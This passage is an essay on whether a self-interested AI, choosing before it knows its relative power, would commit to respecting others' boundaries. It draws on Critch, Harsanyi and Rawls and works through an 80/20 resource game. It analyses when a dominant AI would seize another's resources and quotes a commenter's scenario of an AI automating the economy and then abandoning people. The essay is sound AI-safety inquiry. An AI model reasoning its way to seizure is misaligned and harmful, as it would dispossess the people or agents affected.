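# Would an AI Commit to Respecting Others' Boundaries Before Knowing Its Own Power?

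## The proposal and the ideas behind it

An artificial intelligence may have to decide how it will treat others before it knows how strong it will be compared with them. It could end up controlling most of the resources within reach, or it could survive only because a stronger party leaves it alone. Even a selfish AI might therefore have reason to adopt a rule against taking what others hold, since it could turn out to need that protection itself. The idea borrows from moral and political philosophy, where the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both asked which rules people would choose if they did not know what position in society they would occupy. Rawls called this device the veil of ignorance.

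Suppose a company has trained an AI to run a network of mines, power stations and computing centres, and will switch it on next week in a region where another company's AI already runs its own network. The new AI doesn't know how well equipped or skilled the other is. It may find that it can seize the other network in an afternoon, or that the other can do the same to it. Today it considers a rule that it will leave the other's machines, stores and software alone unless the other consents, whichever of them turns out to be stronger. Under this rule, it gives up whatever it could have taken if it is the stronger one. If it is the weaker one, it keeps what it has as long as the other AI follows a similar rule. The idea interests people who work on AI safety because the second network could be replaced in this example by a town full of people.

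The rule is a policy, meaning a statement of what an agent will do in each situation it might face, including situations that never come about. The AI judges the policy from its prior, the probabilities it assigns before receiving a given piece of information (here, which network is stronger). Economists call a judgement ex ante if the agent makes it before learning its position, and ex post if it comes afterwards. The two judgements can differ even if neither is mistaken. For example, fire insurance is a sensible purchase ex ante for most householders, who have to pay the premium before they know whether their house will burn. Ex post, it is wasted money for everyone whose house did not burn.

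Committing to respect others' boundaries is like insurance against being the weaker party, except that the AI gives up nothing until it learns that it is the stronger one. By then, the danger it was insuring against has passed. An agent that foresees this needs precommitment, a way to bind itself in advance so that it still keeps to its policy when it would gain by breaking it. People do this with signed contracts and with deposits held by a third party. It is much less obvious what could bind an AI stronger than any court.

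### What counts as a boundary

The vocabulary comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the first essay of a *«Boundaries» Sequence* that covers topics from a gap in game theory to the risk of human extinction. Critch uses "boundary" to mean a generalised membrane, a layer of some kind that separates a living system from its surroundings. Examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network, the sustained separation of two social groups, and a national border. "Living system" is deliberately loose and includes a country whose government is too divided to act like a single agent. The boundary must also exist in the world and not only in the system's opinion, so an agent cannot extend its boundary to the Moon by announcing that it owns the Moon.

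A later essay in the sequence, *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, gives the idea a mathematical form. It divides the complete state of the world at each moment *t* into an environment (*E*), a boundary, and an interior, which Critch calls the viscera (*V*). The boundary has an active part (*A*), which the interior mostly controls and through which the system acts, and a passive part (*P*), which the environment mostly controls and through which the system perceives. In a perfect boundary, the outside affects the inside only by way of *P*, and the inside affects the outside only by way of *A*. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the inward leak, or infiltration, by adding up or averaging over time the quantity

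$$I(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1};\; E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t)$$

Infiltration is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much an observer who already knows the system's present state and perceptions could learn about its next interior state and action from the present state of the environment. A matching quantity, exfiltration, measures leaks in the outward direction. Infiltration rises when a hacker rewrites a machine's memory without going through its inputs, but not when a liar deceives the system through its ordinary senses, so leaving someone alone must involve more than low infiltration.

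Critch also requires that the boundary and interior together make decisions that keep this whole arrangement going. This makes it possible to distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. Two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA cross each other's boundaries, but neither violates the other's as long as each opens its membrane by its own decision rule. In the proposal, respecting boundaries likewise means a policy of not taking from, intruding on or controlling what lies inside another agent's boundary without its consent. Extending this idea from an agent's skin to its stockpiles requires a somewhat charitable reading. A store of fuel lies inside an agent's boundary only if something like a fence or border surrounds it, and two agents could disagree in good faith about where that fence or border runs.

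### Boundaries and the disagreement point

Critch's reason for bringing boundaries into game theory concerns bargaining. When two parties can gain by cooperating, many deals usually leave both better off than no deal, so a theory of bargaining needs a way to choose among them. The best-known methods start from the disagreement point, the outcome each party gets if bargaining fails. John Nash's solution, for instance, selects the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over that point.

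The outcome then depends heavily on where the disagreement point lies. Suppose one party holds 80 units of some resource and another holds 20, they can produce 40 more by working together, and each values every unit equally. If failed talks leave each party with its own holdings, Nash's solution splits the extra 40 evenly, and the parties finish with 100 and 40. If the first party would instead seize everything when talks failed, the disagreement point becomes 100 and 0, and the same formula gives 120 and 20. The prospect of seizure moves 20 units from the weak party to the strong, even though no seizure takes place. Rawls described the result of bargaining from an unconstrained starting position as "to each according to his threat advantage", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*.

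The standard solutions treat the disagreement point as a constant. Critch objects that it often is not, because what happens outside the talks can depend on what happens inside them. Someone who receives an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation may go to the police instead of going home, which changes what the other side gets if the talks fail. (Nash himself wrote about this limitation in 1953, three years after publishing the original solution.) A constant disagreement point requires a safe place to walk away to, which for many people is their home. Critch therefore proposes to find the point by asking what protects each party before the talks begin. A physically strong boundary is enough, since the parties can disengage and use their resources behind it. If there isn't one, a social convention may protect the boundary. If there is neither, Critch asks whether the agents would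 have decided behind a veil of ignorance to respect each other's boundaries. If so, they might already have agreed on a convention "acausally", without communicating, because each could work out what the other would conclude.

This last suggestion, a single bullet point in a section Critch labels "research ideas", contains most of the proposal. Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) had described a similar idea, in which strong superintelligences give weak ones extra weight in a pact so that they would do better if they had been the weak ones. Critch returned to the theme in *acausal normalcy*, which argues that norms of respecting boundaries would appeal to a very wide range of civilisations, though Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them.

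In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Gauthier keeps threats out of the starting position without a veil. The parties know everything about themselves, including their strength, but nobody may have reached their starting position by making others worse off. Gauthier's reason for this requirement is that people will not reliably keep a bargain that began in coercion. That is a fair point about rough equals, but it applies much less to a party that could enforce the bargain alone. The veil looks attractive here because it is meant to secure the strong party's commitment before that party knows it is strong.

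### A game with 100 units

Without the 40 units that cooperation would add, the game is very simple. The strong party holds 80 of the 100 units of resources, and the weak party holds 20. The strong party chooses between respecting this split and taking everything, and the weak party has no move. The strong party loses nothing by taking and nobody punishes it, so it is a pure case of a dominant party, an agent that can take what others hold with little loss to itself.

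How much the units are worth depends on the agent, and two versions of utility cover a useful range. Utility equals the number of units in the linear version and the square root of that number in the other.

| Strong party's choice | Units (strong, weak) | Linear utility (strong, weak) | Square-root utility (strong, weak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect the split | 80, 20 | 80, 20 | 8.94, 4.47 |
| Take everything | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 10, 0 |

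The square root describes an agent for which each additional unit matters less than the one before. Going from nothing to 20 units adds 4.47 to its utility, while going from 80 to 100 adds only 1.06. An AI that turns resources into as many copies of some product as possible may have close to linear utility. The utility of an AI that mainly needs enough resources to keep running, and has only minor uses for the rest, seems closer to the square root.

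Before the roles are revealed, each party assigns some probability *p* to being the strong one. If nothing favours either party, *p* is one half. Once the roles are known, the strong party gets more by taking everything under both versions of utility (100 against 80, or 10 against 8.94). Any case for respect therefore has to come from the earlier stage, when a party weighs both rows of the table from the strong and weak positions.

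The game leaves out a good deal. The weak party cannot fight, hide or offer anything, and the strong party cannot take half. The game also doesn't specify how the holdings came to be 80 and 20, and a party choosing before it knows its own power might prefer a different split.

### What the argument needs

For this reasoning to carry an AI all the way from ignorance to restraint, five things have to hold.

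1. The AI is ignorant of its power. Its prior has to give real weight to turning out weak. An AI that puts *p* at 0.999 has little use for protection.
2. Boundary respect is the rule that a self-interested agent would choose under that ignorance. It has to beat a policy of taking whatever one can, and also rival protective rules such as equal shares.
3. The other party's conduct depends on the AI's policy. This condition, policy dependence, means that the other party would act differently if the AI's policy were different.
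4. The AI adopts the policy before it learns how powerful it is.
5. The policy stays in force afterwards, when the AI knows that it is strong and that 20 more units are there for the taking.

The third condition is easy to miss because Rawls's original veil of ignorance meets it automatically. His parties choose one set of rules for everybody, so anyone who votes to protect the weak gets that protection too. An AI choosing its own policy decides only how it will act itself. Its decision to leave weaker parties alone protects them, but benefits the AI only if a stronger party would spare it *because* it has such a policy, perhaps by predicting its choice or by reasoning along the same lines. If the stronger party would take everything regardless, or would hold back regardless, the AI gives something up by respecting boundaries and gets nothing in return, however little it knew about its own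 power.

### Hume's weak creatures

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gives the classic statement of the opposing view in *Of Justice*, the third section of the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. Hume holds that justice exists only because it is useful, and supports this by imagining conditions in which it would be useless. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would bother to mark out property. After a shipwreck, people would seize whatever would keep them alive, regardless of who owned it.

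In another of these cases, Hume imagines a rational species living among human beings, so much weaker than us in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment, whatever the provocation. Hume thinks our humanity would oblige us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but we would not "lie under any restraint of justice" towards them. They could own nothing against our will, and would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. In the terms of the game, they hold the 20 units and we have the only move. Rules restraining our power over them would have no function, since using it would never inconvenience us.

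Compassion is then the only check on the strong, and Hume's own example suggests that it may be a weak one. Hume writes that Europeans imagined they stood in this relation to native peoples ("barbarous Indians") and threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity".

Versions of the view are far older than Hume. In Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the Athenian envoys tell a weaker opponent that questions of right arise only "between equals in power" (Richard Crawley's translation). In the passage from the *Republic* reprinted as *Plato on Justice*, Plato's character Glaucon reports a common opinion that justice is a pact among people who can neither wrong others safely nor avoid being wronged themselves. Anyone strong enough to resist such a pact "would be mad" to join it. In Glaucon's account, people accept the pact because suffering injustice harms them more than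 doing injustice benefits them. The proposal shares this premise. In the square-root version of the game, losing the last 20 units hurts more than gaining another 20 helps.

Glaucon's people, however, have already both done and suffered injustice, and have learned that they are too weak to do without the pact. Hume's human beings already know which species they belong to. The proposal concerns an agent that does not yet know how strong it is and might turn out to be one of the weak creatures.

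## Harsanyi's argument from an equal chance of being anyone

Someone who has to choose a rule before learning their own position faces a gamble. Economists have a standard theory of how to choose between gambles, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. The economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi independently applied this reasoning to the choice between whole societies. At first, Vickrey spent only one paragraph on the idea, in 1945, and Harsanyi two pages, in 1953, according to Mongin (2001) in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*. Harsanyi restated it in 1955 and worked it out more fully in 1977.

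### The impartial observer

Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, distinguishes personal preferences from moral judgements. A millionaire might prefer capitalism to socialism because under socialism they would be a badly paid minor official. This preference is reasonable, but nobody would call it a moral judgement. In Harsanyi's view, it would become one if the millionaire chose between the two systems without knowing what position they would hold in either. People usually do know their position, so Harsanyi asks them only to try to disregard it.

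Harsanyi makes three assumptions about how such an impartial observer chooses. One is that the observer has an equal chance of being anyone. In a society of *n* people, the observer assigns a probability of 1/*n* to taking each person's place, from the best-off to the worst-off.

The observer also takes on the other person's preferences, along with their income, health and social standing. Harsanyi's example is a student dormitory with a lot of fish on the menu. Whether the menu is fair depends on whether the students like fish, and a judge who can't stand it has to put that dislike aside. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, call this requirement the Principle of Acceptance. If Ann prefers one prospect to another, an observer taking Ann's place must prefer it too.

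Finally, the observer chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The utilities come from choices between gambles. For example, suppose someone likes bananas most and coconuts least. If they are indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, then a strawberry's utility for them is exactly halfway between the other two.

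Given these assumptions, the observer's ranking follows in one step. If *U*<sub>j</sub> is the utility of person *j* in some society, the value of that society to the observer is

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\,(U_1 + U_2 + \dots + U_n)$$

A society's expected utility for the observer is the average utility of its members, so the observer is a kind of utilitarian. Suppose three people would have utilities of 12, 6 and 3 in one society and 6 each in another. The averages are 7 and 6, so the observer chooses the unequal society.

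Harsanyi's 1955 paper contains a separate argument for utilitarianism, the aggregation theorem, which doesn't require anyone to be ignorant about themselves. It assumes that every individual's preferences and a judge's moral preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and that the judge prefers one option to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the opposite. The judge must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the judge also treats everyone alike, the weights are equal.

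Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example to explain the adding-up. In one prospect, a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both get fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, one of them gets fruit they like and the other gets a coconut, and the coin toss decides who gets which. Ann's chances are the same in both prospects, and so are Bob's, so the judge has to call the prospects equally good. It therefore makes no difference to the judge whether people get good outcomes together or separately.

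The aggregation theorem is of little use to a self-interested AI because it applies to a judge who already has moral preferences and sides with whatever everyone else would favour. An AI that cares only about its own goals has no moral preferences to make consistent. The impartial observer argument looks more promising because the observer's concern for the worst-off comes from the possibility of being one of them.

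### Rawls and the worst-off position

The parties in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) are in a similar situation, which Rawls calls the original position. They have to settle once and for all what will count as just without knowing their class, social status, or natural assets and abilities, though they know general facts about psychology, economics and other sciences. Rawls holds that they would choose two principles. The first guarantees equal basic rights and liberties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. The second includes the difference principle, which judges economic and social arrangements by how well the least advantaged do under them.

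The difference principle corresponds to a rule of choice called maximin, which is to pick the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Parties using maximin would choose the society with utilities of 6, 6 and 6 over the one with 12, 6 and 3, because the worst-off person gets 6 in the first and 3 in the second.

Maximin requires no probabilities, and Rawls thinks the parties have none they could properly use. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and the original position* quotes his remark that there seem to be "no objective grounds in the initial situation" for assuming an equal chance of being anybody. Rawls accepts that equal probabilities would be reasonable if the parties had to use some, but he thinks probabilities should rest on empirical evidence, which the veil removes. He also argues that a cautious choice is easier to justify to other people, including one's descendants, who will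 have to live with the result.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, replies that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Suppose you live in New York and must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires you to fly out the next day. The worst outcome of going to Chicago is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires you to take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is. It would also forbid you to cross a street, since a car might hit you.

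Harsanyi also thinks that no one can really avoid probabilities. If a stranger offers you a choice between $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and $100 if the candidate loses, you would be foolish to refuse both. Choosing the first bet shows that you consider the candidate at least as likely to win as to lose. In the same way, people who follow maximin act as if the worst case were nearly certain. Harsanyi points out that all the descendants except the worst-off could complain about an ancestor who had given the worst-off undue priority.

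Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, responded by distinguishing maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and gave reasons for the standard that don't depend on the rule. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, also traces the disagreement to moral ideals. On Moehler's reading, Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances expresses an ideal of impersonality.

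This may well rescue Rawls as a moral philosopher, but it's no help with a selfish AI, which would need a reason to use maximin on its own gambles. On that narrower question Harsanyi seems to be clearly right. (The economist Ken Binmore later argued that the choice between the two depends on whether anything can enforce the agreement.)

### The 80/20 game at even odds

Suppose an AI in the 100-unit game has an equal chance of being the party with 80 units or the party with 20, and the rule it chooses will govern both.

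| Rule for the strong party | Average linear utility | Average square-root utility | Worst outcome (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect the split | (80 + 20) / 2 = 50 | (8.94 + 4.47) / 2 = 6.71 | 20 |
| Take everything | (100 + 0) / 2 = 50 | (10 + 0) / 2 = 5.00 | 0 |

With linear utility, the two rules tie. Taking everything moves 20 units from the AI's possible weak self to its possible strong self, and since the two are equally likely, the average doesn't change. The rules would tie whatever the holdings, even if the strong party began with 99 units and the weak party with 1. So the veil gives an AI with linear utility no reason to respect the split.

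With square-root utility, the AI clearly prefers the rule of respect. Its average utility under that rule is 6.71, which is as good to it as having 45 units for certain, because the square root of 45 is 6.71. The alternative's average of 5.00 is only as good as 25 certain units. Respect is therefore worth 20 more certain units to the AI than the alternative, although an equal split would be better still, with a utility of 7.07.

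An AI that used maximin would choose respect with either kind of utility, since 20 units are better than none. It would make the same choice even if its chance of being the weak party were one in a million.

The linear and square-root results differ because the square root has diminishing returns. Harsanyi (1985) values economic equality for the same reason. An extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so spreading income more evenly tends to raise average utility. As returns diminish more steeply, the worst outcome counts for more in the average, and the practical gap between Harsanyi and Rawls narrows. Kenneth Arrow (1973) also thought that Rawls's position did not differ sharply from a utilitarianism that assumes only limited knowledge of people's utilities.

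Increasing returns have the opposite effect. An AI might want to build a machine that requires 90 units and have no use for anything else. Under the rule of respect, it could never build the machine, whichever party it turned out to be. If the strong party takes everything, it has a one-in-two chance of building it. Behind the veil, this AI would therefore choose seizure, even knowing that it might be the victim.

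### Losses and gains from taking

Waste can also support a case for respect, even without diminishing returns. In the game as it stands, seizure takes no effort and wastes nothing, which is rarely true of real conflict. If a quarter of what the strong party seizes is destroyed, it ends up with 95 units instead of 100. A linear AI then averages 47.5 units under a rule of seizing, against 50 under a rule of respect. The two rules tie when nothing is wasted, so any waste at all favors respect. The waste could also happen beforehand, for example if a party that expects to lose everything uses part of its holdings to build walls and decoys. None of this would stop an AI that already knew it was strong, because 95 units are still more than the 80 it would keep under respect.

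But seizure might also increase the total. If the strong party is better at running power stations and can get 25 units' worth out of the 20 it takes, the average under the rule of taking is 52.5, and the linear AI favours that rule. Harsanyi's own examples involve trade-offs of this kind. In one, a doctor has a single dose of an antibiotic and two patients critically ill with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months at most. Harsanyi gives the drug to the healthier patient because it will do more good there.

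Harsanyi stresses that neither patient owns the drug, and says that denying someone a resource to which they have no prior claim is different from using their person or property to serve others. Most defenders of boundaries would agree. But the formula for average utility contains no term for ownership, so it would give the same result if the dose had already belonged to the dying patient.

Harsanyi answers by applying the formula to general rules instead of single acts, an approach known as rule utilitarianism. The right rule is the one that would produce the most utility if everybody followed it in every similar situation. Harsanyi argues that a society does better when its members are bound by a network of rights and obligations that nobody may override for social convenience, except in extreme emergencies. This comes close to a policy of boundary respect, but it rests on the claim that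 secure possession does more good than case-by-case reallocation. That claim is very plausible for a community of people who need to plan their lives, but less obvious for two automated mining networks, since one might be better at mining than the other.

### An AI whose goal is linear in resources

If an AI only wants as many copies of some product as possible, linear utility would also make it neutral about risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that a linear agent considers a moderate amount for certain just as good as a double-or-quits gamble on it, while an agent with square-root utility prefers the certain amount. Boundary respect works as insurance, which has no extra value to an agent that is neutral about risk.

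Such an AI might still have diminishing returns in practice. It would presumably mine the richest ore and build on the best sites first, so the second 50 units would yield fewer copies than the first 50. Having nothing could also be much worse than having a little. An AI with 20 units may be able to keep running and rebuild, but one with none can't, so the value of the first few units includes everything the AI might later acquire. Both effects make a linear goal more like the square-root case, but they depend on the circumstances. An AI spreading across thousands of similar deposits would get about as much from the last as from the first.

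For a linear AI, then, the argument depends on facts about waste, productivity and survival. If these favour respect, they count for an AI that doesn't know its own strength in a way that they wouldn't once it knew it was strong, but not knowing doesn't make it any more averse to being the loser. This suggests that anyone who wants an AI to be open to this argument should consider the shape of its goals as well as what it knows about its own strength.

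### Whose preferences the AI takes on

To average utilities across people, the observer has to put them on a common scale. Harsanyi says we do this constantly, for example when a family has one nut left at the end of a trip and has to decide who needs it most. We imagine being in the other person's place with their tastes and upbringing, and assume that their reactions would be much like ours once we allow for such differences. Harsanyi calls this assumption the similarity postulate and admits that nobody can test it directly, but argues that we rely on the same assumption when we take other people to be conscious.

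Mongin raises a different problem, which would remain even if the observers knew everything about human psychology. A rich banker with worries and a poor shoemaker without any might each understand both lives fully and still prefer the other's. Observers can therefore disagree about whose place it is better to take, and those who disagree will calculate different averages. Harsanyi's conclusion also requires all observers to rank combinations of person and circumstance alike, and Mongin finds no good defence of this assumption in Harsanyi's work.

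The utility scale is also a problem. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, connects an older criticism by the economist Prasanta Pattanaik to the fact that the observer's utility depends on who the observer turns out to be. Doubling every utility that goes with being Bob has the same effect on the observer's choices as doubling the odds of being Bob relative to everyone else, so we can't tell from those choices alone whether the observer has given Bob an equal chance.

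Comparing utility between individuals is even harder for artificial agents. Harsanyi bases such comparisons on the idea that the same basic psychological laws govern all human beings. This gives no reason to expect that the same laws govern two AIs with different designs, or an AI and a person.

The AI in the proposal can avoid most of this, because it doesn't need to imagine having anyone else's preferences. It asks what would happen to its own goals if it turned out to be the weak party, so it only compares its own utility in different positions. This makes it much more like Vickrey's observer than Harsanyi's. Vickrey's observer doesn't know what income they will receive, but keeps their own preferences. Mongin objects that such an observer is not detached enough from their own preferences to make a moral judgement. That is a serious objection to a theory of ethics, but the AI is only trying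 to advance its own goals.

However, it does affect what the weak party can expect. If the weak party is a town of people, a rule the AI chose in case it turned out to be weak itself would protect what the AI would need in their place. The rule would protect fuel, machinery and computing hardware, but it might not protect clean air or quiet nights, since an AI could do without either.

### Whether the theorem supports utilitarianism

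The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark have argued that Harsanyi's theorems don't establish utilitarianism even if all the premises are true. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but the numbers in Harsanyi's formula only represent how people rank gambles. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of 4.47, while a pair with 10 and 0 has 3.16. A utilitarian would call these outcomes equally good, because total well-being is the same in both. Harsanyi's formula favours the equal one, which makes the view prioritarian: it gives extra weight to benefits for those who are worse off.

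Harsanyi replies that people's attitudes to gambles reveal how much things matter to them. Suppose someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, when a fair price would be $1. Harsanyi infers that winning matters to this person at least a thousand times as much as losing $5, perhaps because they badly need a deposit for a car. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the objection but point out that the gap would close if it were correct to be neutral about risks to one's own well-being, which they admit is implausible at first sight.

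The objection only slightly weakens the proposal, since the AI maximises its own expected utility however we interpret the utility numbers. But it does show that the outcome depends heavily on the chooser's attitude to risk. Two AIs equally ignorant of their strength could give the weak party very different degrees of protection because one is more averse to risk.

### Fairness and the lottery of birth

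The economist Peter Diamond raised another objection in 1967. Suppose two people both want a single dose of medicine that can't be divided. Having it is worth 1 to either of them and going without is worth 0. Giving it to either person produces an average utility of one half, and so does tossing a coin for it, so Harsanyi's observer has no preference between the coin and handing the medicine to one of them. Most people think the coin is fairer. Diamond concluded that the axioms of expected utility, which force this indifference, are wrong for choices about other people.

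Harsanyi doubted that randomising has any value of its own. He argued that even if it did, another coin toss would add nothing, because each person has already had an equal chance of being either person in "the great lottery of (pre-)life".

This reply has an awkward consequence for boundaries. If an even chance of being the strong party is enough to make an outcome fair, then seizure is exactly as fair as respect in the linear version of the game, because the party that loses everything also had that chance. Anyone who thinks the weak party still has a complaint must believe that people are owed something in the position they actually occupy that an equal chance can't provide.

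### Why a selfish agent would accept even odds

Mongin finds two steps in Harsanyi's brief defence of the equal chance. The first goes from impartiality to ignorance, and the second from ignorance to equal probabilities. The second step relies on a principle associated with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. A well-known problem is that the resulting probabilities depend on how we list the possibilities. An AI that divides them into "stronger" and "weaker" assigns itself a one-half chance of being stronger. If it splits "stronger" into "much stronger" and "slightly stronger", that chance becomes two thirds.

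Harsanyi can also justify the equal chance by saying that a moral judge ought to give equal weight to everyone's interests, but a selfish AI has no reason to care about that. Its probability of being strong has to be an actual belief, which should depend on whatever evidence it has. Even odds are reasonable if two AIs of the same make are starting up with similar equipment and neither knows anything more, but not if one of them knows that its company spent twice as much on hardware.

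Mongin's version of the theorem lets observers hold different probabilities, and each observer then weights people's interests differently. The AIs in the game can likewise disagree about which rule to adopt, even though neither knows which of them is stronger. Suppose both think that the better-funded AI has a 0.7 chance of being strong. With linear utility, the better-funded AI expects 62 units from a rule of respect and 70 from a rule of taking, so it favours taking. The other expects 38 and 30, so it favours respect. With square-root utility, both favour respect, because the better-funded AI's expected utility is 7.60 from respect and 7.00 from taking.

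## Whether ignorance of power favours boundaries or equal shares

Besides respecting the split or taking everything, an AI that doesn't yet know its strength could choose equal shares, so that whichever party turns out to be strong gives 30 of its 80 units to the other. With square-root utility and even odds of being the strong party, the AI gets a utility of 7.07 from equal shares, compared with an expected utility of 6.71 from respecting boundaries. The diminishing returns that favoured protecting the weak party's 20 units also favour this transfer.

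An AI with linear utility is again indifferent. So the AIs that gain most from having their boundaries protected would gain even more from equal shares. If respecting boundaries is still the right rule for them, ignorance of their own power can't by itself explain why.

### Losses in transfer

Moving resources usually wastes some of them. Fuel burns up on the journey, and machines built for one network may work badly in another. Suppose the strong party gives up *t* units and a fraction *λ* of them goes to waste. At even odds, the AI's average utility is

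$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{80-t}+\sqrt{20+(1-\lambda)\,t}\right)$$

A small first transfer raises this average if less than half of it is lost (1 − *λ* > √(20/80) = 1/2), because a small gain adds twice as much utility for a party with 20 units as for one with 80. If a quarter of each transferred unit is lost, the best rule moves about 19 units and leaves the parties with 61 and 34, for an average utility of 6.83. Complete equality gives a lower average than boundary respect once losses exceed about 29%.

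The break-even point also depends on how unequal the parties are. If they start with 60 and 40 units, losing about 18% of whatever is transferred is enough to rule out any sharing. If they start with 99 and 1, the loss has to be about 90%. Waste in transfer can therefore justify respecting boundaries between rough equals, but hardly ever when one party holds nearly everything.

Sharing could also shrink the total, because a network that expects to hand over its surplus has less reason to build one. Boundary respect is worth as much to the square-root AI as a guaranteed 45 units, so equal shares become the worse rule if they reduce the total from 100 units to less than 90. A drop of that size seems quite plausible, and this is probably the best economic argument for boundaries. The argument is stronger against repeated levelling than against a single division before anyone starts to build.

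### An AI with some idea of its strength

Equal shares do less well when the AI has some evidence that it will be the strong party. The table gives the AI's expected square-root utility at three probabilities of being strong.

| Chance of being strong | Equal shares | Respect the split | Take everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.07 | 6.71 | 5.00 |
| 0.75 | 7.07 | 7.83 | 7.50 |
| 0.9 | 7.07 | 8.50 | 9.00 |

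Boundary respect is the best of the three rules for an AI that puts its chance of being strong between 0.58 and 0.81. At 0.75, the AI ranks boundary respect first, taking everything second and equal shares last. The other party, with a 0.25 chance of being strong, prefers equal shares, but it expects 5.59 from boundary respect and only 2.50 from a rule of taking everything. Two AIs with a rough idea of which is stronger might therefore compromise on boundary respect.

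However, this doesn't single out the existing boundaries, which would need some other advantage to be chosen. If the AI could choose any division, it would prefer an 80/20 split if it had a two-thirds chance of being strong, and a 90/10 split if it had a three-quarters chance.

### Rules that are easy to check

One such advantage is that a boundary is often visible from outside. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* points out that one agent can respect another's boundary without knowing its preferences or its utility function. For example, an agent can leave a bacterium alone by not disrupting its membrane. The best sharing rule in the 80/20 game, by contrast, depends on how quickly returns diminish and how much goes to waste. Each party also has a reason to exaggerate its needs, which is easier than faking a boundary.

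Crude equal shares avoid most of this, since splitting a pile in half doesn't require anyone to compare utilities. But the parties still have to agree on what they are splitting. If one network has plenty of ore and few processors and the other has the reverse, they would need a rate of exchange to work out who owes what to whom.

A rule against crossing boundaries is easy to check, but it can still allow serious harm. In the comments on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), one reader imagines an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone dies, although the AI has not intruded on anybody. The compilation's author replies that an AI which had promised its support would be stealing by withdrawing it, but this applies only if the AI made such a promise. Under a rule of equal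 shares, people would at least have had machines of their own.

Boundaries also suit an agent that has not yet worked out its own goals. Such an agent can't calculate a rule's expected utility, because it doesn't know which utility function to use. It can still see the value of a protected space in which nobody rewrites its software while it decides. This is a good reason to want its mind left alone, but it doesn't favour 80/20 over 50/50. If the agent turned out to be weak, 50 protected units would leave it more options than 20.

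Equal shares need boundaries too, because something must stop either party from taking the other's 50 units the next day. The two rules differ only in where the boundary should be at the start.

### Rules that strangers could guess

Boundaries may also help agents predict each other. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* gives the example of poker players who gain information by deception, such as pretending to match a bet without putting in the full amount. Honest players leave a table that tolerates this for one that doesn't, and the honest tables do better over time. This is a good argument when players can leave, but the weak party in the 80/20 game does not have that option.

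Critch extends the idea to civilisations that never meet. According to *acausal normalcy*, a civilisation should work out which norms nearly everyone who reasoned about the matter would support, because this is easier and safer than trying to strike a bargain with one particular alien society by simulating it. Critch expects these norms to include norms of consent, such as not entering someone's home without permission, and thinks a norm of copying each season's fashions is a much weaker candidate.

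Critch's *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. Suppose two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow but have not said where or when, and cannot contact each other. Most would try the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each knows that the other is also looking for the most guessable answer. This kind of answer is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Critch argues that adding more people makes the guess safer, which makes more people willing to take part.

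Critch then imagines putting moral questions to beings from every plausible kind of civilisation. Each must answer "good" or "bad" without consulting the others, and all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. Critch defines stealing as taking resources across an agent's boundary without permission, in a way that upsets settled expectations about who controls what. The argument that they would call it bad has five parts:

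1. It is easy to make a case for "stealing is bad". Anything with plans and internal structure needs some of that structure to stay in place, so most civilisations, weighted by population, would probably develop norms against stealing.
2. It is hard to make a case for "stealing is good". If that were the norm, every part of a civilisation would have to guard its supplies against every other part, and long-term plans would fail.
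3. The difference between these two cases is itself easy to notice.
4. Each respondent expects the others to notice it, which makes "bad" the obvious answer to converge on.
5. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the answer that this enormous population would give.

By "bad", Critch means only that stealing counts against a plan, and other considerations may outweigh it.

The argument doesn't favour any particular division of resources. Critch says it presupposes no system of property, since even a communal society needs stable expectations about who controls what. Critch's further examples include a norm of upholding stable boundaries, but no norm about how much anyone should hold. An equal split is also easy to guess. Two strangers who came across 100 unfenced units would probably think of it first, but if they found 80 and 20 behind separate fences, they might well think first of leaving the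 fences alone.

### Whether the answer depends on being human

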